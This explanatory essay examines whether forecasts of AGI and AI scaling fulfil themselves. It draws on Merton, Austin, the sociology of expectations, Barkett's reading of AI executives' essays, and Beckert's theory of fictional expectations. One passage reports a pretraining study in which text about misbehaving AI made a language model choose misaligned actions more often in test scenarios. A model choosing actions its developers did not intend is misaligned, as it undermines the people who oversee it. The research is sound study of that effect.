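# The sociology of expectations and self-fulfilling forecasts of AGI and AI scaling

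## What does it mean for a forecast to make itself true?

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believed it, and would have failed if they had not. Sociologists have studied such forecasts since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in banking, schools and race relations. Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will soon do could also be self-fulfilling, because the people who decide where money, chips and researchers go read them.

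Suppose the managers of a company that trains language models expect a larger model to be better than their current one. They tell investors this, the investors pay for chips and electricity, and the company trains the larger model, which is better. The expectation probably did a lot to get the model built, since few people pay for a training run that they expect to disappoint. But it may have contributed nothing to the model's quality, which could follow from the training whatever anyone believed. And if a rival was about to train much the same model anyway, the expectation may have changed little except which company released it.

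### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and forecast dates vary with them. Machines that outperform humans at every task and the full automation of labour both sound like AGI, but AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports these results.

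A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive, usually expressed as probabilities. In a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Many forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s.

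Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, and the hardware that supplies it. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and compute. "Error" has a narrow meaning here, roughly how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers fit the formula to models they have already trained, then use it to predict the error of a bigger one.

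A scaling law is therefore a conditional forecast. If someone trains a model of a given size on a given amount of data, the error should come out near a given figure. The formula doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for the training, or establish whether a low enough error amounts to AGI. On that last point, Sarma and colleagues observe that optimists and sceptics about scaling both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but disagree about whether the gains will carry over to really new tasks. Anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive has to take a position on all of these questions, including whether the training will be funded.

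### Merton's bank

In 1928 the American sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem. People act on what they believe about a situation, so a mistaken belief can have real effects. Those effects don't necessarily make the belief true. A man who wrongly believes that his house is on fire will run into the street, but his belief won't cause a fire.

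Robert K. Merton, another American sociologist, described the special case in which a belief's effects make it true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing, and it can quickly turn much of its assets into cash. One Wednesday, depositors who have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent start queuing to withdraw their money. The queue gives other depositors a reason to believe the rumour, and they join. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so even a sound one cannot pay everybody at once. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed and the rumour is true. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right from the beginning, although the bank was sound before the rumour spread.

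Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts with a false belief. The bank in his example was solvent and would have survived for years without the rumour. If it had already been insolvent, the depositors would have been right, and the run would at most have made it fail sooner. A forecast that would have come true anyway is not self-fulfilling, even if many people believed it and acted on it.

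This condition is easy to overlook. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of catastrophic risk from AI, presents the Thomas theorem and Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy as a single illustration. It concludes that people's reactions to AI will depend on how they interpret it as well as on its objective impact. That conclusion is very likely right, but only the Thomas theorem is needed to support it. It leaves open whether those reactions will bring about what people expected.

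Merton's bank was hypothetical, so he could stipulate that it was solvent. It is harder to establish that a real bank was solvent before a run. Merton's evidence from real banks was that American bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 to 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. Insurance removes depositors' reason to run without making the bank's loans any sounder, so the fall is what one would expect if fear alone had caused many of the runs. But other banking laws came in at the same time, and many of the weakest banks had already closed. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a more careful approach in which economic historians try to predict each failure from the bank's earlier finances and from outside shocks. Self-fulfilment then becomes a plausible explanation for the failures they cannot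 predict.

Requiring a belief to be false is also awkward for forecasts. The rumour concerned the bank's present condition, which anyone with access to the books could have checked, but no such present fact can contradict "AGI will arrive by 2030". Biggs, writing with other examples in mind, loosens the condition to "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have produced a different outcome. This seems the right change. He also requires that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, and since they know this, Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A founder who tells investors that their money will make the model possible is no more deceived than the drivers are, so a strict reading of Biggs would exclude many AI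 cases. The causal condition is the one that matters for judging a forecast, and it applies whether or not anybody is fooled.

Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by predictions of its return. In the opening example, predictions seem to have little effect on how much error a model of a certain size makes on certain data, but more effect on whether anyone trains the model. They can still influence the error somewhat, because engineers who expect a gain from scale will search harder for the methods that deliver it.

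### Describing and doing

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) distinguished utterances that describe, which are true or false, from utterances that perform an act, which he called performatives. For example, a person who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing the bottle christens the ship by saying the words, rather than describing a christening, provided the circumstances are right (she must be the person appointed to do it).

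Austin also gives the example "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." Saying this creates a bet once somebody accepts, but it has no effect on the rain. "It will rain tomorrow" is only a description, and so, normally, is a forecast of AGI. Announcing AGI for 2030 does not produce AGI in the way that saying "I do" produces a marriage.

Later in the same lectures, Austin discussed what people bring about *by* speaking, such as persuading, alarming or getting someone to act. He called these acts perlocutionary. Unlike christenings and bets, which take effect by convention, they depend on what listeners go on to think and do, and the speaker may not have intended the effects. Austin noted that one can say "I warn you that" but not "I convince you that". A forecast can change the world in this causal way, so only evidence about its audience can show that it did.

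The boundary is less clear in practice. The words alone do not show whether Austin's example, "It is going to charge", is a plain statement or a warning. Similarly, "We will have AGI by 2030" can be a warning when a safety researcher says it and something close to a promise when the head of a laboratory says it to investors. Austin had doubts about the whole scheme, and in a 1958 note he wondered whether all utterances would turn out to be performative. Social scientists have since extended "performativity" to cover the causal effects of theories and models on the things they describe. This usage is helpful, but applying the label does not prove that an effect occurred.

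### Four cases and one test

Biggs distinguishes a self-fulfilling belief from one that merely tracks reality by asking whether changing the belief would change the outcome. For a forecast, this means asking what would have happened without it.

Sometimes a forecast comes true without influencing the outcome. Suppose an engineer fits a scaling law to some small training runs, writes down the error that the big run should reach, and shows the note to nobody. The company has already paid for the big run, and the error comes out as predicted.

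A forecast can also be very influential without fulfilling itself. Suppose the head of a laboratory forecasts AGI by 2028, investors respond by building data centres they would not otherwise have built, and 2028 ends with better models but no AGI. A less obvious case is a forecast of AGI by 2035 that attracts enough investment to bring AGI forward from 2033 to 2031. That forecast came true, but it would have come true without the investment. A forecast with a date fulfils itself only if AGI arrives by that date and would not have done so without the forecast.

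The company in the opening example meets this standard only if its investors would have refused to invest without the forecast and nobody else was about to train a comparable model. If both were true, the claim that a better model would exist by next year made itself true.

A forecast can also change behaviour in a way that makes the forecast fail. Merton mentioned this "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but left it aside. Suppose experts forecast that an AI system will cause a serious cyberattack within a year, companies tighten their controls in response, and no attack comes. The experts look mistaken, but their warning may have prevented the attack. A forecaster who foresees such reactions could look for a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after everyone has reacted to it.

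The test is hard to apply to real events. Medical researchers can apply it to pain relief. As Biggs describes, they give one group of patients a painkiller openly and another group the same drug secretly through a drip, and the difference in pain between the groups is the contribution of belief. Researchers can't do the same with a training run that needs billions of dollars, because the people providing the money know what they are buying.

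Another possible explanation is that the stated belief was a pretext. Biggs raises this objection to Merton's own main example, the claim that white Americans denied Black children a decent education because they believed them less intelligent. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have led to better schools. A technology company could likewise cite AGI as the reason for data centres that it would have built for its cloud customers anyway.

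Funding may also influence forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) attributes many changes in AGI timelines to funding cycles and competition between companies, but its examples only partly fit that explanation. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In June 2025, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These are different kinds of statement from different people, but the dates are only two years apart after fourteen years of very uneven funding. It is still reasonable to worry about the direction of causation. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the signals with real predictive value because investors are making informed bets with something to lose. If AGI forecasts attracted some of that capital, anyone who cites it in support of the forecasts is partly counting the same belief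 twice.

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. One fear is that models pick up the behaviour from these descriptions, so that predictions of it help make themselves true. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters) that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They gave each version scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended. The version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the version trained with most discussion of AI filtered out. The figure was 51% when synthetic documents about misbehaving AI were added and 9% when documents about well-behaved AI were added.

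So the talk did contribute something, but most of the misaligned choices remained after the filter had removed it. The filter also took out science fiction and general discussion of AI along with any predictions. On a second set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the extra text about misbehaviour made no difference, with both versions scoring 40%. After the further training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and safe, the model with the extra text chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for the later training to target. Other ways of adding such text, however, did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Similar material made the forecast more likely to come true at one stage and less likely at another, and nobody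 could have predicted that from the text alone.

There is no filtered version of the whole AI industry to compare, so much of the research traces how belief turns into action. The sociology of expectations, developed by Harro van Lente, Arie Rip, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and others, studies how public promises about a technology coordinate the people who might build it. One way this happens is through a promise-requirement cycle, in which an accepted promise becomes a demand on those who made it. Jens Beckert's theory of fictional expectations concerns investors and firms that act on imagined futures no one can calculate. Donald MacKenzie's Barnesian performativity, which Biggs regards as Merton's idea under a new name, occurs when people's use of a model makes the world more like the model.

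## How do promises about a technology become obligations to build it?

People who call a technology promising mean only that it may turn out well. They don't take on an obligation, as someone does by promising to repay a loan. The sociology of expectations studies how such talk comes to bind people. In this literature, an expectation is a public statement about a technology's future that others take into account, so an engineer's private beliefs don't count. Nerlich (2017) concludes that when these sociologists discuss promises, they care less about whether the promises are kept than about what happens when someone describes a future. Other people act on the description, for instance by investing, and their actions bring that future closer.

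The approach goes back to *Promising technology*, the doctoral thesis of the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente (1993). He argued that statements of expectation protect research projects and even make them obligatory, because promises turn into requirements. He looked for this in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the new field of membrane technology, and in the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Arie Rip worked on the idea with him, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) turned it into a research programme in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a journal editorial that van Lente co-wrote. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of AI companies, Barkett (2026) summarises the argument in a form weaker than self-fulfilment: promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

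### The promise-requirement cycle

The cycle begins when someone makes a promise, usually a vague one. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the early pictures of possible worlds as diffuse. Vagueness can help at this stage because a chemist, a minister and an investor can each see something they want in the same picture.

Once a promise circulates, other people have to take a position on it. A firm that hears a new process may replace its own can join in, argue back or wait. Waiting also counts as a position, because the managers will have to explain why they waited if the promise is fulfilled. This is one reason people help spread promises they only half believe.

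If enough people accept a promise, it enters an agenda. "This could work" becomes "someone should find out how to make it work", and the vague picture is replaced by specific functions a device would have to perform. Those functions justify a budget and a project. They also define what sociologists call a protected space, where researchers can work for some time without competing with established products.

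The protection comes with an obligation. Researchers who accepted money to make something with stated properties now have to make it, and the official who defended the spending has to insist that they do. The promise has become a requirement, often without anyone writing the bargain down. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe technological promise in van Lente's work as "a tacit contractual language". When the researchers meet part of the requirement, they usually make a narrower promise about the rest, and another round begins. Borup and Konrad say that repeated rounds may close the gap between the promise and the technology, but not always. The gap is also much wider than in ordinary shopping, where a buyer soon finds out whether a washing machine does what the seller said.

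Van Lente worked this out most fully for membranes, thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. Industry uses them to purify water and separate gases. He studied the rise of membrane technology in his thesis, and again with Rip in a 1998 article. They focused on how membrane technology became a field that people saw themselves as belonging to, rather than on who invented which membrane. They found that a social world had grown up around the promise of a future technology. People talked about membrane technology as a field before it existed as one, and this talk helped to create it.

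In a field like this, the cycle might begin when a researcher says that membranes will let factories separate liquids without boiling them, which would save a lot of energy. Chemical companies that boil liquids have to decide whether to believe it. A ministry adds membranes to its list of technologies to support and funds a programme, and laboratories that used to call their work polymer chemistry start calling it membrane research. Some years later the ministry asks for a membrane that survives in a real factory, and by then professors, students and suppliers have jobs that depend on producing one.

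The membrane study is good evidence that a promise about a technology can bring together people who then try to build it. It is weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling forecast, because organising a field does not guarantee that its membranes will let the right molecules through. Firms that needed cleaner water might also have developed much of the technology piecemeal, without anyone announcing a field.

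Borup and Konrad noticed that the word "nanotechnology" similarly brought together existing research in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some of the scientists found the label both useful and limiting. "AGI" is useful in the same way because people who work on language, robotics or mathematical reasoning can all present their work as a step towards it.

Van Lente used the television race to illustrate the promise that Western culture attaches to technology in general. He borrowed the term "ideograph" from the study of rhetoric to describe the word "progress". Ideographs, which also include "justice" and "freedom", are words that people readily endorse even though it is unclear what they have agreed to. A technology seen as progress starts with an advantage because its opponents seem to oppose progress itself.

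The French sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly extended this idea to whole research systems. He describes a "regime of technoscientific promises", in which scientists and firms normally get support by competing to promise the most attractive future. Governments fund them partly because they fear another country will get there first. A modest proposal does badly in such a system even if it is accurate. It is also harder to credit any one forecast with much influence, because if one enthusiast had kept quiet, another would probably have won support instead.

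### Using old promises to judge new ones

Brown and Michael studied what people do with their memories of earlier technological promises when they hear a new one, using the case of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative, ran focus groups with members of the public, and read documents going back two decades or more. They call recalling what people once expected of the future "retrospecting prospects" and using those memories in arguments about the future "prospecting retrospects".

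In the early 1990s, genetic engineers found ways to give animal tissue some of the markers of the human immune system, and pig organ transplants seemed only a few years away. One British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Most of the people Brown and Michael interviewed about this period told the same story of early promise and later disappointment. A government regulator recalled people believing that everything would be easy once they had overcome hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ. The regulator's committee was chosen before that expectation failed, when everyone was thinking about whole organs and not about cells for treating the brain, so it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists.

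The interviewees disagreed about whether the same thing would happen with stem cells, then the new hope. A kidney surgeon admitted that he and many colleagues had not realised how long xenotransplantation would take. He still expected stem cells to meet fewer obstacles, arguing that putting a pig kidney into a human being goes against basic biology. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, where Dolly the sheep was cloned, expected stem cells to hit "the same brick walls" and blamed the excitement on the need to raise money. Brown and Michael point out that such statements also influence what happens next, because the surgeon's helps build support for stem cells and the researcher's hinders it.

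People argue about AGI in much the same way. Sceptics recall earlier decades in which AI researchers promised too much and lost their funding. Enthusiasts reply that those researchers had far too little compute.

The interviewees' story is an example of a hype-disappointment cycle. Borup and Konrad describe how expectations gain strength and then break down, sometimes suddenly, so that they no longer coordinate people. The expectations may later grow again, in the old form or a new one. Brown (2003) observes in *Hope Against Hype* that early hopes are rarely in proportion to later results. Consultancies also sell hype-cycle models. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine explain in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that these models are meant to show investors how far a technology has developed.

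Brown and Michael find this reasoning circular. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then explain the hopes by its youth. Without an independent measure of how far the technology has come, nobody can tell whether it is near a peak of hype or just improving quickly. Researchers in the field also had doubts about the pattern, and the programme of the Expectations Network's *Utrecht 2003* workshop put a question mark after "Hype-disappointment cycles as a general phenomenon". Disappointment can also be premature. The Roslin researcher wondered whether xenotransplantation would ever have a second phase, but in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

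### The certainty trough

To escape the circle, Brown and Michael looked at how close people were to the scientific work. They took the idea from Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the history of nuclear missile guidance. People who produce technical knowledge see how much can go wrong, so they are fairly uncertain. Those who use the knowledge without producing it are more confident. Outsiders and people committed to a rival technology are more uncertain again. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users sit in a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

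The interviews only partly fit this pattern. The Roslin researcher, who was close to the laboratory work, doubted the promise of stem cells, while the surgeon, a likely user, was hopeful. But these are only a handful of people, and the surgeon's view of xenotransplantation fits less well. He had experience of its immunology, so he was not remote from the work, yet he still underestimated its difficulty. Brown and Michael concede that the trough does not explain how expectations change over time. They suggest that it narrowed as more people learned of the obstacles.

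Scientists who run companies are a further difficulty, because they are close to the work yet sound very sure of it in public. Brown and Michael answer that such a scientist has two roles. As a researcher she produces results and knows their weaknesses, and as an entrepreneur she uses them to attract investment. She can move between doubt and certainty without feeling a contradiction. She has an incentive to sound certain, because she can gain as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and the public bear most of the loss if the product never arrives.

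### Two essays about AGI

Barkett examines how the heads of two AI companies make their promises, combining the sociology of expectations with the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. This is a shared, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare nations, and Barkett applies it to firms.

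Barkett analyzes two essays from the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 10,000 words long, in October. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording, framing and omissions support its author's authority. Because the two men lead competing companies with different attitudes to risk, Barkett reasons that features common to both essays probably owe something to the companies' position as well as the writers' personalities.

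Barkett identifies four rhetorical operations in both Amodei's and Altman's essays. In the "self-exemption move", a writer rejects the role of prophet but makes predictions like one. Amodei says that grandiose talk by AI leaders often puts him off, then guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Altman's essay is the clearest example of "teleological naturalization", which makes AGI look like the next stage of history instead of the result of choices by particular firms and investors. It traces history from the Stone Age through agriculture and industry to an Intelligence Age.

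"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and then making it part of an optimistic story. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, but adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. "Implicit indispensability" means presenting the company as essential to the future without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions revenue or obligations to investors, and in both, "we" can mean the company or all of humanity.

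Barkett's reading of Amodei is persuasive, but the parallel with Altman is less exact. To show self-exemption in Altman's essay, Barkett quotes the remark that AI's arrival "will not be an entirely positive story", which Altman follows with a reference to the tremendous upside. Altman is conceding a risk, which makes the remark a good example of qualified acknowledgment, but he does not disown prophecy as Amodei does.

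It is also hard to infer a cause from the resemblance. Barkett thinks the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this rhetoric, but accepts that imitation, coordination and market pressure may explain some of it. Two essays about how good the future could be would probably have much in common anyway, and Barkett acknowledges having no comparison with a company in a similar position whose leader writes differently. The study also includes no evidence about readers, and the essays alone cannot show whether any investor or engineer acted differently after reading them. Barkett therefore treats the essays as attempts to establish a vision, without claiming that they succeeded.

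### The cycle in AI laboratories

The essays do show that the leaders of major laboratories voice the promise in public. There is also plenty of evidence that others have to take a position on it, since rival executives give their own dates and survey organisers ask researchers for theirs. AGI is also on the agenda. OpenAI put it in writing in its 2018 charter, which commits the company to trying to build AGI.

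Money has followed the promise, but further evidence is needed to show that the promise attracted it. The protected space is harder to identify. A laboratory that loses money for years while its backers wait for AGI looks like one, but many young technology companies lose money. AI companies also have paying customers, who want software that works now and whose demands have little to do with AGI.

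The step in which a promise becomes a requirement is the hardest to observe. Good evidence would be a contract that releases money only when a laboratory reaches a stated capability, or records of a board dismissing a chief executive over a missed date, but such documents are mostly private. OpenAI and Microsoft did agree that some of Microsoft's rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI, but that is a consequence of success rather than a penalty for failing to deliver. A company can also choose another definition of AGI, which weakens any requirement to reach it.

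Requirements are probably easier to find when the promise is about the next model. A company that tells investors a larger model will be better also gives its engineers a target, much as Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, gave chipmakers one. Here the cycle of promise and requirement could affect how good the model is, as well as whether anyone pays for it.

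The certainty trough seems to fit AGI badly, since the heads of laboratories are close to the work and often sound more confident than outsiders. The dates reported earlier also suggest a poor fit, because Hassabis expected AGI much sooner than the median researcher in the 2023 survey or the superforecasters of 2022 did. The comparison is rough, since these forecasts were made in different years and used different definitions. An early date also does not imply certainty. Someone who is sure that AGI is a century away is more certain than someone who places it anywhere between 2028 and 2060.

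The two roles Brown and Michael describe may explain some of the confidence, because the head of a laboratory both oversees the production of results and uses them to raise money. A better test would be to ask the people who run the experiments, anonymously, and compare their answers with what their employers tell investors. If the experimenters were just as confident in private, the two roles would not explain that confidence.

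Insiders could also be confident for other reasons. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so their confidence may have come before their closeness to the work. They also see new models before the public does, and may know more. And people learn different things from close experience in different fields. Researchers in xenotransplantation overcame one immune barrier and then found others. Someone who trains language models may have watched the error fall as predicted several times in a row, and still not know what the next model will be able to do. Barkett notes that developers are uncertain about the capabilities of their own systems. It therefore matters whether a survey asks insiders about the trend in error or about what a particular model will be able to do.

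### What would count against the theory

One objection to the sociology of expectations is that it can explain any outcome. If membranes succeed, sociologists can say the promise brought people together, and if pig organs fail, they can say the promise was hype. The problem seems worse given Konrad's argument, from within the field, that people interpret a project's results in light of the same expectations the results are supposed to validate. An expectation can then survive a failed trial because people see the failure as a temporary setback.

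This criticism is partly unfair, because the theory is about how a technology attracts people and money. Whether the technology works is mostly a question for biologists and engineers. Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing representations of the future from actual events, and they observe that promises can meet resistance from "recalcitrant materials". The failure of pig organs in the 1990s is therefore consistent with their account.

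However, a theory of how promises mobilise people should also explain when they fail to, and the case studies help less with that. Membranes, high-definition television and xenotransplantation had all attracted plenty of attention before sociologists studied them. Promises that everybody ignored are harder to study because there are few people to interview. Memory is also a problem. Brown and Michael warn that people tend to revise their earlier expectations to fit how things turned out, but much of their own evidence comes from people looking back about ten years.

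Some findings would count clearly against the theory that promises become obligations. If money and staff usually arrived before the promise circulated, the promise would look like a justification for decisions already made. If technologies with similar technical prospects received similar support regardless of how much people promoted them, promises would matter little. It would count equally against the theory if researchers who won funding with a bold promise came under no more pressure to deliver than those who had promised little, because promises would then help attract support without creating an obligation.

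The theory also implies that people will coordinate less when expectations collapse. Suppose confidence in AGI fell sharply while customers kept buying existing AI products. If companies then cancelled many planned data centres, that would suggest the promise of AGI had been supporting the investment, although bad technical news could have caused both the loss of confidence and the cancellations. If companies kept building at the same rate, demand for existing products would better explain the investment.

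## Why do investors act on futures that no one can calculate?

A promise about a technology has little effect until someone funds the work. Investors pay now for a share of profits that may arrive years later or never. Jens Beckert, a sociologist at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, has tried to explain how they decide.

He starts from the claim that many important economic decisions involve uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities, so people can't make them by calculation. Instead, they imagine a future and act as if it were going to happen. When many people imagine the same future, it motivates them to act and helps them coordinate.

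### Risk and fundamental uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Someone who bets on a single number at European roulette faces risk. She knows all 37 possible numbers and the chance of each, so she can calculate her average loss in advance. Under fundamental uncertainty, people cannot list all the possible outcomes, or they have no sound basis for giving them probabilities.

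*Imagined futures* (Beckert, 2013) attributes this uncertainty to the complexity of economic life, the choices other people have yet to make, and novelty. Novelty is especially troublesome with technology, because a new invention has no past cases to count. *Uncertain Futures* (Beckert and Bronk, 2019) adds that people respond to inventions in inventive ways. Even a forecaster who foresaw the invention would not know what competitors and customers would do with it.

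Beckert criticizes the theory of rational expectations, associated with the economists John Muth and Robert Lucas. The theory allows for some people to forecast badly. If a thousand bakers use all the available information to guess next year's price of flour, some will guess too high and others too low, but their errors will roughly cancel out. Bakers who make the same mistake every year lose money, and either learn or go out of business. Beckert and Bronk accept that such assumptions may hold in a stable world. But bakers can learn from a new flour price every year, while AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and investors who misjudge it may not get another chance.

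People can still put a probability on AGI, and they usually do so when they give a timeline. Bayesian statisticians would say that a probability only has to express someone's degree of belief. This seems right, so fundamental uncertainty does not prevent investors from calculating, but it does make the result less authoritative. People who understand roulette will agree that a given number has a 1 in 37 chance of coming up, whereas two well-informed people can look at the same evidence about AGI, estimate its probability at 10% and 60%, make no mistake in their arithmetic, and reach opposite decisions about the same shares. Beckert would look for the source of their disagreement in the futures they imagine.

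### What "fictional" means

Beckert (2011), in *Imagined Futures*, calls expectations formed under such uncertainty "fictional", a term he borrows from literary theory and explains through the work of the philosopher John Searle. According to Searle, a novelist who writes that it was raining in Dublin only pretends to assert it. She isn't committed to its truth, but she isn't trying to deceive anyone, because her readers know the convention. Beckert similarly describes these expectations as "pretended representations of a state of affairs", in which people treat an imagined future as if it were already fact.

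A fictional expectation may still come true. "This company will earn $10 billion in 2035" is fictional today because nothing observable can show whether it is true. The word does not imply fraud either. Beckert notes that people discussing the financial crisis often called fraudulent accounts "fictional", but he uses the term differently. A founder's lie about last year's sales is not a fictional expectation, because it is a false statement about the past.

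Rational expectations are correct on average because they track the real probabilities. Fictional expectations concern futures whose probabilities are unknown, so people accept them if they are convincing. But investors are stricter than readers of novels. They compare an expectation with the facts they have and, unlike novelists, may revise it when events go against it.

Beckert points out that investors don't have to believe the story themselves, as long as they believe that others do. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away can sensibly buy shares in an AI laboratory if she expects enthusiasts to pay more for them next year. A high share price is therefore weak evidence that the shareholders expect AGI.

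### What imagined futures do

*The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) lists four effects that Beckert assigns to fictional expectations. They coordinate people, influence the future by changing what people do, encourage innovation, and give people something to fight over.

Beckert illustrates coordination with Guido Möllering's study of a semiconductor industry workshop, where competing firms discussed future methods of lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips. Nobody knew which method would succeed. The firms compared expectations and learned which problems the others thought most important and how long each step might take. This helped them choose what to develop.

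How directly an expectation can influence the future depends on what is expected. A forecast that a price will rise can fulfil itself fairly easily, because people who believe it buy, and their buying raises the price. In October 2010 the investor Jim Rogers said he expected gold to reach $2,000. Even so, gold did not pass that price until 2020.

Beckert also describes how investors in 1997 took a crisis in Thailand as a sign of trouble elsewhere in Asia. They withdrew money from Korea, even though its economy was very different from Thailand's, and so caused the difficulties they had feared. This resembles Merton's bank run, except that Korea may not have been sound beforehand, since its banks had taken on heavy short-term debt abroad.

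German firms that moved production to China in the mid-2000s had a different experience. Geny Piotti interviewed managers involved, some of whom compared the move to the Gold Rush. The media and business organisations had encouraged the euphoria, and the moves often lost money. The expectation of profit changed where firms produced their goods, but it could not make the factories profitable. Similarly, believers in AGI can raise a laboratory's value by buying its shares, but buying shares can't make its models work.

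*Imagined Futures* (Beckert, 2016), which developed the theory at length, distinguishes it from performativity on this point. Beckert argues that forecasts matter because they create expectations that prompt economic activity, whether or not the predicted future follows. This claim about influence is easier to defend than the claim that forecasts generally fulfil themselves.

According to the argument about innovation, nobody can deduce a really new product from existing knowledge, so someone has to imagine it first. Beckert (2017), in *Die Historizität fiktionaler Erwartungen* ("The historicity of fictional expectations"), adds that most projects that start with high hopes fail, but that exaggerated hopes secure the resources to find out which ones work. That may justify some exaggeration, but it does not show that a particular project deserves the money more than its competitors.

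Because expectations direct money, people compete to influence them. Beckert cites Sophie Mützel's research on biotechnology firms developing treatments for breast cancer. The firms' stories about their research affected share prices and informed rivals of their plans. Beckert and Bronk conclude that when nobody can calculate the future, influence belongs to those with the power to make their story count. Their best-known example is Mario Draghi's statement in 2012 that the European Central Bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, which calmed the markets. Draghi had that power because he ran a bank that could create euros.

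Beckert and Bronk argue that people's interests depend on the future they imagine. A company has an interest in owning more data centres, for example, only if it imagines customers for them. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who thinks that interests and power explain investors' decisions and that the stories have no effect, although it leaves open how often the story came before the interest.

### What makes an imagined future credible

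Investors ignore most of the futures that people describe to them. According to Beckert, they suspend disbelief when a story is coherent, fits the facts they know, and seems plausible. It also helps if the story comes from someone influential or appeals to hopes for a better society, as investment in renewable energy does.

Past successes can make a story more credible too. In the early twentieth century the American inventor Frank Shuman sought investors for solar power stations in Egypt. As Beckert recounts, Shuman reminded them that a few years earlier people would have thought it crazy to expect a profit from flying machines, and now there were aeroplanes. The comparison shows that experts and investors can be too pessimistic, but it is very weak evidence for solar power, because a promoter of almost any unlikely machine could have made the same comparison. Promoters of AGI who cite earlier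 breakthroughs that sceptics ruled out face the same difficulty, unless they can also show that the technical problems are similar.

### Forecasts as tools of the imagination

Beckert (2021) fits investors' many forecasts and models into a theory about imagination by counting business plans, economic forecasts and technological projections among the "instruments of imagination" that firms use. A business plan turns a vague idea, such as selling software to hospitals, into a list of costs, prices and dates. Writing the list may reveal that the idea cannot work. Beckert and Bronk stress that people facing an uncertain future still have some guidance, because existing institutions and past investments limit what they can reasonably expect.

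Forecasts are useful even when they are inaccurate. Economic growth often falls outside the range forecasters gave, yet governments and firms still spend millions on forecasts. Beckert and Bronk think this is partly because forecasters notice new trends while preparing them. A shared forecast also gives people a common assumption to plan around, and a manager whose project fails can point to the forecast as evidence that she took proper advice. Beckert compares calculation under uncertainty to a tranquilliser that lets people act when they might otherwise freeze.

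Models become dangerous when people forget how much they assume. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' risk models implied that such a crash would be something like a 25-standard-deviation event, so unlikely that nobody should ever expect to see one. Many banks relied on similar models and were wrong at the same time. Beckert and Bronk therefore recommend using several different models, which would also be sensible for AGI timelines.

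### The calculation behind a funding round

In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round in which OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes the round as the largest by a private technology start-up to that date, with the explicit aim of funding AGI research.

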